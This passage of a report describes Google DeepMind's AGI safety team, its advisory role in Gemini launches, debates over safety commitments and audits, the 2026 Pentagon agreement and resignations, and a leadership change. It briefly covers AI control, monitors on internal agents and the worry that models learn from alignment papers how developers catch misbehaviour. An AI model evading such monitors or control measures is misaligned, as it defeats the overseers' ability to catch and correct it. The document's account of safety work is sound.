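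9. Each product that uses the model has its own launch review. Google may introduce the product gradually, to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions, and applies stricter rules for users under 18.
10. After launch, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse.

Steps 6 and 7 may be a single decision. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate for the governance function, since it already approves releases, but Google does not say so in its 2026 *Progress Report*. The function could also be a smaller group of executives who decide on severe risks before the forum meets. That group could stop a launch on safety grounds alone, whereas if the forum made both decisions, it would weigh warnings from ASAT's researchers against the commercial case for launching.

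The RSC's role in the process is also uncertain. It reviews GDM's projects against the AI Principles, and a new Gemini model is GDM's largest project, so RSC members have presumably given advice well before the launch meeting. Google has added a later check for the Frontier Safety Framework. At least once a year, it assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment.

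Outsiders see the process mainly through the documents in step 8, which Google has not always published on time. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that British lawmakers had accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over the late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lawmakers complained that the first model card had no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google again replied that it was keeping its commitments.

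Google was more open about Gemini 3 than about the previous generation. In the February 2026 *Progress Report*, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent evaluators. Google did not say which organization had produced which finding, and it had left the testers' names out of its main report on the model's severe risks.

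## How much influence does the team have inside Google?

ASAT can advise Google but cannot stop it from launching a model. Listeners' most common question for Shah's December 2025 interview was whether the team had a veto. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the team's role is "essentially advisory". If Pichai disagrees with its recommendation, his decision stands.

Shah also disliked the question, because it treats the team and the company as opponents. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. If he thought a model was unsafe, he would tell his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agreed, she would recommend to the next level up that Google not launch it. Dragan had started as head of safety and by then co-led Gemini's post-training. ASAT's warnings therefore reach senior leaders through someone with standing among the people who build Gemini, but she also shares responsibility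 for the work she might have to delay.

### What the team has achieved

The best evidence of the team's influence is what Google has adopted. The Frontier Safety Framework needed support from people across the company, and Shah argued in early 2025 that they would have ignored his team if Google did not take AGI safety seriously. Google published the framework's first version before AI companies made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, which supports his argument. Google later put ASAT's probes into Gemini and the team's monitors on the agents that staff use. By December 2025, GDM's security team was hiring engineers to work on AI control alongside ASAT. Shah expects Google to rely mainly on control, in the medium term, to argue that a misaligned Gemini could not do serious harm inside the company.

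Shah said in early 2025 that none of the team's projects was short of computing power and that people were much scarcer. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team. ASAT has since taken on Deep Alignment, whose researchers repeatedly retrain Gemini models, so it probably needs more computing power now.

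Shah conceded that some of the people whose agreement he needs do not take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent work can take priority over it. He said that Google's bureaucracy sometimes blocks work for silly reasons, but that he escalates the cases that matter and researchers can work on another project while they wait. Nicholas Carlini, who left GDM over its limits on publishing, found the bureaucracy a much bigger obstacle.

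It is also unclear how many colleagues the team has persuaded. GDM used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. With perhaps one exception, they named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. Interest in safety inside the lab may therefore come more from advances in AI than from ASAT's arguments.

### A hundred constraints

Gemini is hard to change even when Google wants to change it. Google has to produce one set of weights that follows instructions, behaves safely, works in many languages and responds quickly, all on the same serving system. Shah guessed that there are about 100 such requirements, and they interact. Training data meant to make Gemini safer can make it worse at something unrelated, and then Google can't use the data.

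Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. When a new problem appears after launch, it mostly adjusts filters outside the model, which are easier to update but cannot fix everything. Shah advises outsiders to think of GDM, and probably its rivals, as "apathetic" rather than hostile. He believes the companies do care, but people who want a change have to explain exactly what to do and show that it will not damage anything else.

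Shah recommends that researchers who want a company to use their work build datasets, tests and monitors, which are fairly easy to add. Methods that slow down every answer, or that connect systems belonging to different teams, are much harder to add. ASAT's record mostly fits this pattern. Google uses the team's tests and monitors, but there is no public sign that it trains Gemini with debate or MONA, which would change the training process. Shah thought companies might plausibly adopt MONA now that they train models on longer tasks. He speculated that it could speed up learning, because an overseer can reward each step separately.

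The probes are the main exception, because they were hard to build into Gemini. Google's safety framework had prompted the company to start early, and that formal obligation probably helped.

GDM's response to jailbreaks followed the same pattern. Shah says GDM did not try to stop them at first, though outsiders took the ease of jailbreaking as proof that companies could not align their models. The models were too weak for any misuse that worried GDM, and it started working on defenses when they became stronger. Waiting is a sensible use of limited effort, as long as Google notices in time that a model has become dangerous.

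Deadlines also limit the team. Google wants to release finished models as soon as possible, so the designers of any test required before launch are under pressure to make it fast. ASAT can ask for more time, but only up to a point. Shah would rather test at regular intervals instead of before every launch, and rely on the safety margin built into the alert thresholds. This depends on AI progress staying smooth, which Mowshowitz doubted when he reviewed the team's plan. Shah makes an exception for a model's tendency to do harm, because small changes in post-training can alter it. Google checks before every launch whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and holds back any model that does badly enough.

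### Promises or inspectors

Many people who worry about AI want companies to make firm safety commitments. Shah opposes this, partly because the best course of action keeps changing. A few years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add papers on alignment to pretraining data so that models would be better at alignment research. Many now want to remove such material, because a model might learn from it how to play a malicious AI or how its developers plan to catch it misbehaving. A company that had committed to adding the papers would now be stuck with that policy.

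Shah also thinks such promises do not bind anyone. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to Google's framework, used the word "commit" often, and later versions used weaker language. Shah approved of the change and thought the original strong wording had been a mistake. On this one point he trusts Google more than Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and promises only what it expects to do.

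Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, gave several reasons to want commitments anyway. Commitments help a company resist later temptation, give outsiders something specific to demand, and let rivals coordinate, which could slow a race. The public has no particular reason to trust Shah's colleagues to act well when the time comes, even if he does. Some promises would also be hard to regret, such as giving access to any outside evaluator who meets reasonable standards.

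Shah agreed that promises of access are better but still saw problems. Weapons tests produce information that could help an attacker, and many evaluators may protect it less well than Google does. Wiblin replied that people can only predict how a company will behave in a dangerous future from how it behaves now. Shah wants people to judge companies on work that reduces risk, such as testing models, informing governments and planning for future problems. He would refuse requests that only make a company spend resources to show it cares.

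Shah's preferred remedy is expert oversight. Independent auditors would spend a long time inside a company, look at the details and publish a report, probably with some redactions. Wiblin compared this to central banks, whose staff are in constant contact with the banks they supervise, and Shah said that was almost exactly what he wanted. But Shah doubted that the political climate would allow a law requiring companies to let auditors in, and without one, access depends on the kind of voluntary promise he considers unreliable. This is the weakest point in his position, and it makes Wiblin's proposed commitment to access more attractive than Shah acknowledged.

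Google gave the UK AI Security Institute and several companies early access to Gemini 3, but this access was narrower than an audit. Shah cares most about whether auditors can see individual test examples and how Google graded them, because that would let them check whether the results support Google's conclusions.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a stronger system, in which an American standards body would receive new models 30 days before launch and could lead to a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted independent testing before public release. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz called the proposal good but short on detail.

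Scorecards are an easier way to apply outside pressure. Shah's favorite is AI Lab Watch, where Zach Stein-Perlman rates companies on how well they guard against catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman reads policies and model cards almost sentence by sentence, and Shah believes at least some of the site's conclusions, which he says is unusual for a scorecard. If the companies came to accept the ratings as fair, they might compete to be the safest. In December 2025, Shah wasn't sure the site was having any useful effect yet.

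### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The military already had Gemini for unclassified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that it had been available to all defense personnel since December 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar classified agreements. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

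Nolan reported that more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on GDM's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that the letter had more than 600 signatures and that he signed it before news of the agreement broke.

Turner's essay describes in detail how he tried, as a safety researcher, to change a decision at Google. His campaign began in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use", he shifted his efforts to stopping Google from agreeing. He expected a mass resignation of ordinary engineers to fail but thought one irreplaceable person might succeed. He chose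 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act.

Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner cites a New York Times report that Google employees' signatures on the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not sign an agreement of that kind.

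Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, on his own time, that would have let Google work with the military within limits. It banned targeting without human control and untargeted surveillance, and set up a seven-member review body:

- The chief scientist would appoint the members, and Google's cloud division would have two seats.
- The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.
- It could only give advice, but if managers overrode it, all of Google's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report.

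Turner sent this to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to subordinates, who were enthusiastic but said he would hear nothing for months. When he pressed the senior staff for a quicker decision, they did not reply. Google signed the contract, and Turner found out from a group chat. He objected that the contract's ethical terms say only what the military "should not" do, which makes them non-binding and, in his view, weaker than OpenAI's.

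Turner could not see everything that happened inside the company, and he acknowledges that one senior person worked hard to stop the agreement. He also credits Google with an ethics review that led it to stop bidding for a drone contract, but argues that such a review cannot weigh the benefits and harms of classified uses that Google will never hear about.

The dispute was about who may use Gemini and for what, which is outside ASAT's technical work, so it is weak evidence of how Google would treat a warning about a misaligned model. It is better evidence about Shah's advice to outsiders. Turner's proposal was specific, allowed for the cloud division's interests and had praise from legal experts, yet the people Hassabis had chosen apparently never assessed it. However, unlike a technical change to Gemini, the proposal conflicted with what a powerful customer wanted.

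Turner concludes that society needs binding rules and cannot rely on having well-motivated people involved in decisions. Shah would presumably reply that Google's 2018 AI Principles show how little a written promise is worth, since Google removed the ban on weapons in 2025. But Turner notes that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. They constrained Google for a while, and it had to change them publicly before it could act differently.

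Anthropic's case also suggests that a promise is more binding in a contract than in a company's own policy. Anthropic weakened its safety policy when it wanted to, but the restrictions it defended against the Pentagon were terms of an existing contract, which neither side could rewrite alone. Shah was objecting mainly to promises in blog posts. Turner's proposed contract terms would have been harder to abandon, though the Pentagon would have had to accept them.

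Like Turner, René Mayrhofer, a security leader at Google, resigned over the agreement. He complained that top management made such decisions without internal debate, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). In May, GDM staff in London began trying to form a union, the first formal attempt at a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognize it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which staff the union would represent, and Google said it was negotiating in good faith.

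### The leadership change of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai announced that Hassabis would stop running GDM day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Dean left the same day to start a company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that Google called the two moves unconnected. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but said there was no public evidence that the Pentagon agreement had caused it.

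Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI approached. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes a more geographical change, in which Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View within the past year and taken oversight of Gemini with him. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and the lab was losing some of its independence. Google denied this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Both accounts could be partly true, since much of the leadership can stay in London while the person with the final say works in California.

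The effect on ASAT is mostly unknown. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the safety teams in their published messages. Google was still advertising ASAT jobs that month, and Dragan was still presenting its safety work in October. The AI responsibility team, though, was due to leave GDM for global affairs. It isn't public whether Dragan's place in the chain of command has changed, or how Kavukcuoglu responds when she or Shah objects to a launch.

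There are reasons to expect the team to lose some influence. In the 2025 interview, Shah cited Hassabis, who founded DeepMind partly out of concern for safety, as evidence that the company cares about safety. Hassabis now advises the lab instead of running it. Kavukcuoglu also took over when the lab was under intense commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's strongest released model behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. A lab in that position is less willing to accept safety changes that might delay or weaken a model.

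The change may still make little practical difference. Hassabis had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for about a year, so ASAT's concerns about Gemini had probably been reaching Kavukcuoglu already. ASAT was also expanding from London into the San Francisco Bay Area, which should help if decisions move to California.

### The pace of AI development

Shah has not campaigned to slow AI down. He thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about whether AI would take over the world, and that good evidence is the best way to settle it. In December 2025 he thought the next step in scaling up models was safe, but said that at some point the next step might not be. A reader of *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview posted on a forum, interpreted this as a willingness to support a pause once danger is imminent.

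Others at Google went further in July, when 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dragan signed as Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. On July 28, 191 of the 1,134 signatories were from Google, compared with 330 from OpenAI and 533 from Anthropic.

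*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, even if it reduced growth. Hassabis said of Amodei's proposal that the "direction is correct" but the details needed work (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). By then, however, Hassabis no longer set Gemini's schedule.

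In a Financial Times interview, Kavukcuoglu called leadership in AI the company's top priority (Morris, 2026, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves*, carried in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan on November 29). He also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International summarized the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

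The next day Google's rivals proposed limits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Google does not appear to have responded publicly to either proposal by December 5.

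Kavukcuoglu's remarks matter for ASAT's work because a marked acceleration of AI progress is one of the framework's Critical Capability Levels. They are consistent with Google's October finding on Gemini 4 Argon if AI is speeding up many separate research tasks but has not yet changed the overall rate of progress by much. If it does, the framework's stricter requirements would apply, and ASAT would have to persuade a lab that is trying to catch up to accept the resulting delay.
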